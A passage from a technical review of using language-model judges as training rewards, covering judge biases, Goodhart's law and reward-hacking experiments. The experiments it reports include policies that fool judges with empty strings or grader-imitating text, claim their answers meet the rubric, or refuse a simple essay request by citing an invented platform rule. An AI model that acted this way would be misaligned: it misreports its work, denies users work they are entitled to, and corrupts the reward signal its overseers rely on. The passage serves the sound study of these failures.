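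Other judges use only part of their scale. In the story-element study, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring grades out of seven. The judges' apparent preference for their own selections was 0.18 points across all ten judges, but only 0.003 without these two. A judge that gives nearly everything the same grade doesn't mark down its own weak work, which can look like favouritism.

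On a three-level interactivity scale, a lenient judge gives both good and excellent conversations a 3, so training can favour one over the other because of noise or extra credit for style.

### Biases in long conversations

A judge may give the last few turns too much weight when it grades a whole conversation. A researcher could test this by putting the same mistake near the start of one copy of a conversation and near the end of another, then comparing the grades. EYT-Bench offers less direct evidence, because its judge scored each reply separately. The judge scored empathy 0.18 points higher than people did in early turns and 0.50 points higher in late ones. Its empathy scores would therefore rise by about 0.3 points between early and late turns even if people's scores stayed the same.

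A judge can also miss details from early in the conversation. Researchers know more about this problem in assistants than in judges. In one *Hy-MultiTurn* task, the user mentions having a cat and asks for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later. A model that has lost track of the cat may suggest lilies, which are poisonous to cats. On such tasks, the best configuration earned 71% of the available credit and the worst 19%. Ye and colleagues also found that models often took a word such as "it" to refer to something recent when the user meant something from much earlier.

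These results describe models that answer users, but developers often use the same models as judges. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, each criterion specified which detail the judge should check, while an interactivity judge usually has to find such details alone. If the user says at the start that the heating has been off for nine days and the assistant asks about it 20 turns later, a judge that misses the first message will treat the question as relevant and give credit for over-asking. The risk is smaller in CollabLLM, whose training conversations lasted only about five turns.

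### Which features a policy can change

Training can exploit a judge's bias only if the policy controls the feature that affects the score. The policy controls the length, formatting, warmth and self-praise of its replies. It can also end a conversation with a friendly summary that raises the grade of the last turn, and it can gradually adopt the judge's own style. It doesn't control the order in which a developer presents replies, which model does the judging or how lenient that model is.

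Some of these changes add almost nothing to CollabLLM's token penalty. The table shows how often a change would have to raise the grade by one level to offset its penalty, again assuming that one rubric level is worth 0.5. The token counts are invented.

| Change | Extra tokens | Maths and coding | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text and bullet points | 10 | 1% of conversations | 0.2% |
| One warm or self-praising sentence | 20 | 2% | 0.4% |
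| Padding | 500 | 50% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, the token penalty discourages padding, especially in maths and coding, but does very little to discourage formatting, flattery or self-praise.

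## Why optimisation magnifies a judge's errors

A judge that grades ordinary conversations well can still be a poor training reward, because the harder a developer optimises a model for its score, the more often the model produces replies that the judge overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

### The case for trusting the score

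The argument for training on a judge's score has three premises:

1. The judge agrees with people about ordinary replies.
2. Training keeps the policy's replies ordinary.
3. The judge's errors don't follow features that the policy can change.

If all three are true, a policy that scores higher is a better policy. Each of them is partly true.

Judges agree with people to some extent, but many agreement figures mix replies to different prompts, while training requires ranking several replies to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four replies to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came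 from prompts where the replies were all good or all bad. Choosing the reply GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

The scoring scale caused part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two replies directly, and its share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised both figures. The judge's random errors would also partly cancel out over a training run.

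The second premise is harder to defend, because the purpose of training is to change the replies. Suppose that, among the replies people checked, longer ones were usually better. A judge that rewards length would then agree with people. Once the policy writes much longer replies, extra length may stop helping, but the judge would still reward it. Penalising the policy for moving far from its starting model limits the total change, but a small change, such as a question at the end of every reply, can be enough to exploit a bias.

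As for the third premise, the policy controls several features that judges overrate, including length, formatting and warmth. The best defence is that a policy can only learn to exploit an error it comes across. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, quantify this as "exposure", which is how often the policy produces a flawed pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. They studied maths judges that sometimes accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. Their policy almost never wrote such things by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 replies matching any of the 14 patterns they tracked.

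This defence is much weaker for an interactivity judge, because chat models' replies already contain questions, bold headings and expressions of sympathy. In their experiments with rubric rewards, Wang and colleagues also found that policies discovered a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. This probably applies to questions, since many of them are useful. An optimiser can also find a bias without being given a hint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that found a judge's sensitivity to keywords because using the keywords raised its score more easily than doing the task better.

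Training can turn a judge's minor bias into a major one, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose 10% of a policy's replies end with a needless question. The question lowers a reply's true quality by 0.2 points, but the judge overrates these replies by 0.5, so they score 0.3 points higher than the others. Training then makes the question more common until every reply ends with one.

| | Before training | After training |
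|---|---|---|
| Replies with a needless question | 10% | 100% |
| Average overrating by the judge | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Change in average score | | +0.27 |
| Change in average true quality | | −0.18 |

Before training, a comparison with human ratings might not detect an average error of 0.05. Training increased that error tenfold, to 0.5. Random noise in the judge's scores wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't consistently raise the scores for any particular habit.

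### The arithmetic of selection

The simplest way to optimise for a score is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n replies to the same message, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, so we can calculate its effect exactly under simple assumptions.

Suppose a reply's true quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring reply of 16 is therefore on average 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 units above the mean score.

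Only part of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

quality gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so 1.25 of the 2.5 is a gain in quality and the other 1.25 is error. The error is this large even though the judge made no unusual mistakes, because the highest score tends to go to a reply that is good and that the judge also happened to overrate.

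The table repeats the calculation for judges with smaller and larger errors.

| Standard deviation of the error | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Optimising against the least accurate of these four judges produces the largest rise in score but the smallest real improvement. A developer who chose a judge by how much the score rose would therefore pick the worst one.

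Choosing from more replies also widens the gap between score and quality. If the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, the highest-scoring of four replies gains 1.46 in score and 0.73 in quality, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 gains about 4.6 and 2.3. Quality keeps rising under these assumptions, so the only harm is that the score exaggerates the improvement. Quality falls only if an assumption fails, for example if the judge's errors are larger on the kind of reply that scores highly.

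### What averaging can and can't remove

Because averaging repeated gradings reduces only the noise, it improves selection only up to a point. Suppose the error in the example is half noise and half bias, so each has a variance of 0.5. Four independent gradings cut the noise variance to 0.125, and the best of 16 replies then gives:

| Gradings averaged | Variance of the error | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
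|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| A judge without errors | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Four gradings achieve most of the possible benefit. Even an unlimited number leaves the quality gain well below that of a perfect judge.

Using different judges helps more if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work with the standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges, where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

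variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If ρ is 0, four judges cut the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.5, they cut it only to 0.625, as in the table, and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.5. In one test of automatic judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

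They also prove that nobody can detect shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates conversations that contain questions by one point, the scores are the same as if those conversations really were one point better.

### Rare but very large errors

Picking the highest-scoring reply may not improve quality if the judge occasionally makes an enormous mistake. Suppose most errors are about one unit, but one reply in 1,000 is overscored by more than 100 units, and the size of these large errors varies widely. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of many thousands of replies, the winner will almost always be one of these overscored replies. Quality differences of one or two units hardly affect which of them wins, so the winner is no better on average than a reply chosen at random.

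A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed errors can remove the whole benefit of optimisation. A policy can reach any average score, however high, while staying very close to its starting model and performing no better. It only has to produce a hugely overrated reply very rarely, which barely changes its overall behaviour. A penalty on distance from the starting model therefore doesn't prevent the problem.

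If the errors are light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty instead raises quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, at least on replies like those a chat model would write, which suggests that their errors were light-tailed too. But they think errors in practice probably depend on quality, so the proof that quality keeps rising may not apply.

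The strict form of this failure can't happen with CollabLLM's interactivity score, because a three-level scale limits how far a grade can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents it. But a bounded score can still be wrong about every reply with a particular feature, as in the needless-question example, where quality fell even though every error was 0.5 points.

### How quality rises and then falls

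Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a policy for a learned reward before true quality declined. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the better reply in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold model's score.

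They plotted the results against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. For each reply the new policy writes, the reply's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the starting model, and the KL is the average logarithm of these ratios. A KL of 0 means that the policy has not changed. For best-of-n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

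A policy can have a small KL divergence from its starting model and still change one habit completely. If the starting model ends 10% of its replies with a question, a policy that always does so, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Choosing the best of 26 replies from the starting model gives about the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed these curves, where d is the square root of the KL:

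- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 16 replies gains 0.99, the best of about 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains 1.16. The small model's own score kept rising after the gold score started to fall.

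The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL can't be used to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given KL, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

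To explain the curves, they used a classification of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. It has four types, illustrated here with the user whose heating is broken:

- Regressional: the winning letter is partly good and partly lucky, as in the selection arithmetic.
- Extremal: the judge grades letters of normal length well, but also gives high scores to a ten-page letter because it has only learned that longer is better.
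- Causal: good letters often follow several questions because careful assistants ask more, but adding questions doesn't make an assistant careful.
- Adversarial: the policy deliberately manipulates the judge.

Regressional errors make the score exaggerate the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to extremal errors. They didn't expect adversarial errors from their GPT-3-series models, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

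*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of true quality, so its results share some of the weaknesses of any judge. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and added a limit that depends on the training data. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit on the gain by only about 40%. They compare the process to picking the best of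 many random draws with noisy feedback, which is essentially the selection arithmetic. They tested best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of replies, but didn't train a policy.

These curves show that a score can keep rising after quality has peaked, so a CollabLLM developer can't tell from the score when to stop optimising. The curves don't give the stopping point either, because they describe reward models trained on comparisons, while an interactivity judge is usually a general chat model with a rubric in its prompt. The judge's values of α and β are unknown, and measuring quality with a gold model ignores any difference between that model's preferences and what users want.

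### How GRPO magnifies a single mistake

The training algorithm can also enlarge errors. GRPO, which verl's version of CollabLLM uses, gives each reply in a group an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reply's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose that seven of eight replies get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.5.

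1. The average is 7.5 / 8 = 0.9375.
2. The seven replies are 0.0625 above the average, and the odd one is 0.4375 below it.
3. The standard deviation is 0.177.
4. The seven replies each get an advantage of 0.0625 / 0.177 = +0.35, and the odd one gets −0.4375 / 0.177 = −2.47.

This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. Dividing by eight gives +0.38 and −2.65.

The size of the gap does not affect the advantage. If the odd reply had scored 0.99, its distance from the average and the standard deviation would both be 50 times smaller, and its advantage would still be −2.47. A score of 0 would also give −2.47. By contrast, a group split evenly between two scores gets advantages of only +0.94 and −0.94. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, GRPO gives the largest advantages in groups that are almost unanimous. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty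 bias, because such groups usually come from very easy or very hard prompts.

With a three-level rubric, a nearly unanimous group can easily result from one mistake. Suppose all eight replies deserve the top grade, but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly marking down each one. All eight get the top grade in 66% of groups, and these ties provide no training signal. In another 28% of groups, the judge makes exactly one mistake, and training strongly penalises a reply that was as good as the rest.

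Random mistakes of this kind mostly cancel out, but if the judge tends to mark down replies that ask nothing, each group where it does so pushes the policy towards asking questions. For example, a user might only want a letter's spelling corrected. Seven replies correct it and add a needless question, one only corrects it, and the judge gives that one a 2 instead of a 3. That reply gets −2.47, the same as if it had been useless.

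The same arithmetic applies when a judge scores a reply too high. If seven replies get 0.5 and the judge wrongly gives an eighth a 1, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.47. Lyu and colleagues calculated that a wrongly accepted answer received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, because few other answers in a hard problem's group were accepted.

When replies do differ in quality, noise can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's errors as independent and normally distributed. If their spread equals the spread of true quality in a group of eight, a reply one standard deviation better than average gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time, and a reply half a standard deviation better gets one about 30% of the time. Most replies are within one standard deviation of the average, so such reversals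 would be common.

A finer scale produces fewer ties but allows small score differences to be magnified more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards can only be 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group of eight whose rewards aren't all equal varies by a factor of at most 1.51. By the same calculation, the factor is about 3 for a three-level score, and about 9 if the reward averages three such scores, as CollabLLM's does over its simulated continuations. A one-level difference in one continuation can then produce the same advantage as a two-level difference in all three.

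Li and colleagues call this a worst case. One of their training runs with fractional rewards became unstable, but another worked well after they controlled the length of the outputs, and dividing by the standard deviation improved its results. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports clearer harm in a model trained to forecast events. Dividing by the standard deviation made the model's stated probabilities less accurate, though the model picked the right outcome about as often.

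Some variants of GRPO change this step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO discards groups in which all the rewards are equal. Discarding those groups saves computation, but groups with a single mistake remain. Without the division, a reply marked down by one level gets −0.44 and one marked down by two levels gets −0.88, so a smaller mistake has a smaller effect.

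## Experiments in which models learned to exploit a judge

In theory, a policy trained on a judge's scores will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. This is hard to test because a rising score looks much the same whether the policy is improving or learning to exploit the judge's errors. The second case is called reward hacking, in which the policy raises its proxy reward, the score used in training as a stand-in for true quality, without getting better. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have planted a known bias in the reward or chosen tasks such as maths, where a program can check the answers without influencing the training.

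### A planted bias

Wang and colleagues, who wrote down the split of a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built a training environment called CHERRL in which they add the bias themselves. Two judges read every reply. One grades it against the task's rubric from 0 to 1, which gives the clean score. The other only checks whether the reply has a certain feature, and the reply earns a bonus if it does:

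proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The policy trains on the proxy score, and the researchers track it alongside the clean score. If the proxy score rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is collecting bonuses without improving at the task.

A bonus of 0.5 is half the clean scale, which is a large but not unrealistic bias. A judge makes an error of the same size if it gives a 3 to a response that deserves a 2 on a three-level interactivity scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

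The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the training algorithm was GRPO. Qwen3.5-27B filled both judging roles. Each run used one of two datasets, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) or HealthBench, and one of four biases:

- words: a favoured word or phrase, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a "feel free" closing on HealthBench;
- tone: a warm or reassuring closing;
- self-praise: a statement that the reply is good or meets the requirements;
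- format: a fixed layout in three parts.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average gap between proxy and clean scores and the share of top-scoring replies with the feature had both reached their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all replies received it.

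| Dataset | Bias | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None seen | |
| HealthBench | Format | None seen | |

In the six runs with hacking, the proxy score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The models also did worse on separate benchmarks. The next table gives IFBench scores, which measure instruction following, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench scores for those trained on HealthBench.

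| Reward used in training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With bonus for format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| With bonus for tone | No hacking | 43.2 |

On the instruction task, all three models that learned to exploit the judge ended up worse than the model they started from. On HealthBench, the word and tone biases removed most of the policy's gain, and only self-praise left it worse than it was before training.

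Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a model judge, mostly did not reflect the damage. The self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the model trained with the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to the self-praising style.

The clean score avoids the planted bias, but it still comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and reflects any other biases that model has. Two of the researchers graded replies from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

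### Why some biases surface sooner

Wang and colleagues separate a bias's discoverability, or how soon the policy finds it, from its exploitability, or how fast the behaviour spreads afterwards.

They explain discoverability by how often the feature goes along with good replies. The odds ratio in the first table measures this over the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good replies than in other replies. For example, if 20% of good replies have the feature, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10% of other replies have it, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

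Early training makes good replies more likely, along with anything that tends to appear in them. A feature with a high ratio therefore spreads a little before its own bonus has much effect, and the policy then receives that bonus more often. The clean score tends to make a feature less likely if it is more common in poor replies.

The table fits this explanation, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the odds ratio and the starting step. But with only six runs, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 6% of the time. The ratios are also unreliable, since the one for the format bias was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The best-supported result is that self-praise had by far the lowest ratios and took more than 450 steps to appear on both datasets.

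The odds ratio leaves out how often the policy shows the behaviour, which must also matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs without hacking had none because the behaviour was so rare in those tasks that training had almost nothing to reinforce. Hacking might have emerged in a longer run.

Shrinking the bonus delayed hacking without preventing it. For the word bias on HealthBench, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3.

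How readily a policy exploits a feature seems to depend on how easily it can produce that feature. In five of the six hacked runs, the behaviour became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the three-part format. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the right words every time, a warm tone in 99% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. The format also took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of replies, whichever of the three bonuses they used. A bigger bonus evidently didn't help the model with a difficult feature, although this is based on only one such feature.

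### A judge as the only reward

A planted bonus applies whenever the feature appears. Flaws in real judges are less consistent, and a judge may accept a bad answer on one problem and reject it on the next. Lyu and colleagues studied existing flaws in seven open judges and tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered maths problems. The judge compared each answer with the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker separately recorded which answers were really correct.

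The exploits were replies that contained no maths. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, which fall into a few kinds: meaningless text such as a lone "{", bare claims that the answer is correct, text that imitates an instruction to the grader or the grader's verdict, and openings such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

They based their predictions on exposure, which combines the policy's habits with the judge's errors:

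exposure = replies per step × share of replies with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

It is the number of replies per step that would earn an undeserved reward at the start of training. One run, with 256 replies per step, illustrates this.

| Pattern | Share of replies | Judge wrongly accepts | Exposure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an advanced method proved the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited from step 60 |
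| Calls the answer correct and only gestures at a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never exploited |

The policy exploited the first pattern, which it produced more than three times as often as the second, although the judge accepts the second far more often. Someone who tested only the judge would therefore have worried about the second pattern.

The original policy almost never wrote any of these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

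The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, each 300 steps long. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 was that pattern the one the judge accepted most often, and in only 2 was it the one the policy produced most often.

Those 12 runs began from three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Ten further runs, with predictions recorded in advance, make the result more convincing. In six of these, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different ones. Exposure predicted the right pattern every time, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. In the other four, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern exploited in three of the four runs.

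Exposure is a poor predictor of what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. The judge accepted the replacement more often. Once most replies in a group use the same pattern, another spreads only if it works more reliably.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Among the runs with planted patterns, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the empty replies on both kinds of problem, but GRPO gives a wrongly accepted reply a larger advantage on hard ones. The policy did not learn to exploit patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 on easy problems, though in one run on hard problems it exploited a pattern with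 an exposure of 1.92.

The experiment used one small policy and math problems with reference answers. The planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy never exploited the judge. The results support using exposure to rank a judge's known flaws, but they don't show how often such exploits would arise without planted patterns.

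### Accuracy and how judges fail

Lyu and colleagues found a case where choosing the more accurate judge would have been a mistake. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check maths answers. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original was 93.3% accurate. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

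Fine-tuning apparently made the judge better at judging ordinary answers but easier to fool with odd ones. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't reveal this because it contains almost no such replies. The policy never exploited xVerify-0.5B-I, the smallest judge, which accepted each of the planted strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

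Accuracy looked more useful in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), where nothing was planted. The judges received a school maths problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, which is closer to how a judge grades a conversation. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy before training and after 150 steps with each judge as its reward.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
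|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Every judge accepted more answers by the end, but none of the policies had improved. The larger judge in each family did less damage. Size didn't explain all of the differences, though, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave quite different results. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong ones by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69).

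In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so that policy could have improved with a better reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy didn't clearly improve in the control run. Its flat result with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge may therefore have little to do with the judge, but the weaker judges contributed to the steep falls.

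The two studies probably disagree about accuracy because the exploits were different. In the second, the policy wrote fluent solutions that contained a mistake. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A test on ordinary answers includes plenty of mistakes like that, but it doesn't include a lone "{", the exploit in the first study.

### Judges that reason before grading

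A judge that fails because it grades too quickly might do better if it reasons first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general chat requests. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge, meaning that its scores stood in for true quality. The researchers trained smaller judges to predict those scores, from 0 to 9, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then used each judge's scores as the reward for training several policies.

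| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.86 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.86 | Rose strongly |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha. They would have been a poor predictor of reward hacking here, since the judge with the highest agreement still led to it and a much smaller judge apparently didn't. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

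The last judge's apparent success was mostly not real. When the researchers read replies from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with it, they found that the model had learned to refuse requests. In one case, the request was for a 350-word essay on habits, and the reply claimed that platform rules forbade writing text. After that came a line marking the end of the reply, then praise for the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 replies, and all of them used this strategy.

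The trick fooled the gold judge, and still did after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which grades the Arena-Hard benchmark and had played no part in training. On creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's baseline in about 90% of comparisons, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5. Two other policies trained with the same judge did much worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

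Although a judge that wasn't used in training is usually a good check on one that was, here both had the same weakness, and only reading the replies revealed the problem.

### Self-praise that nobody planted

A habit similar to the self-praise in CHERRL has also appeared without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B checking each reply against a rubric. One model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it increasingly described its answers instead of giving them.

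When asked to derive a physics formula, one model wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this response full marks. A second model, trained on its own drafts to match a larger model's word-by-word predictions, supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the first model's replies and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged replies, this time telling it to give no credit for claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889. The stricter instruction may have slightly lowered the scores of some sound answers, but a drop of about half suggests that much of the first model's score had come from claims.

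The habit probably started in the imitation stage. The larger model was told to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have both met the requirements and claimed to meet them. The smaller model could copy the claims more easily than the content, and the judge then rewarded them. The smaller model would then have picked up the habit through exposure to ordinary training data.

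*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on instruction following in which models wrote long evaluations of their own replies to fool the judge. The CHERRL paper lists several systems that drifted into self-praise, flattery or excessive length.

### When the judge is right and the reply is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how judge errors build up when none are planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checking rubric items. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models whether the policy deserved the credit it had newly earned on those items.

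With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, so the effect isn't confined to the smallest models.

The wrongly credited items fell into three groups of similar size, in which the reply met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or addressed the right topic without making the right point. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have got better at triggering ordinary mistakes without discovering any special trick. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure of hacking, the growing gap between the training judge and a stronger one,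 because a judge that is lenient by a fixed amount can't make the gap grow.

The stronger judge had a problem that better checking wouldn't fix. After a model was trained with this judge on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they graded without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies scored higher for completeness (+1.07) but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and especially conciseness (−2.91).

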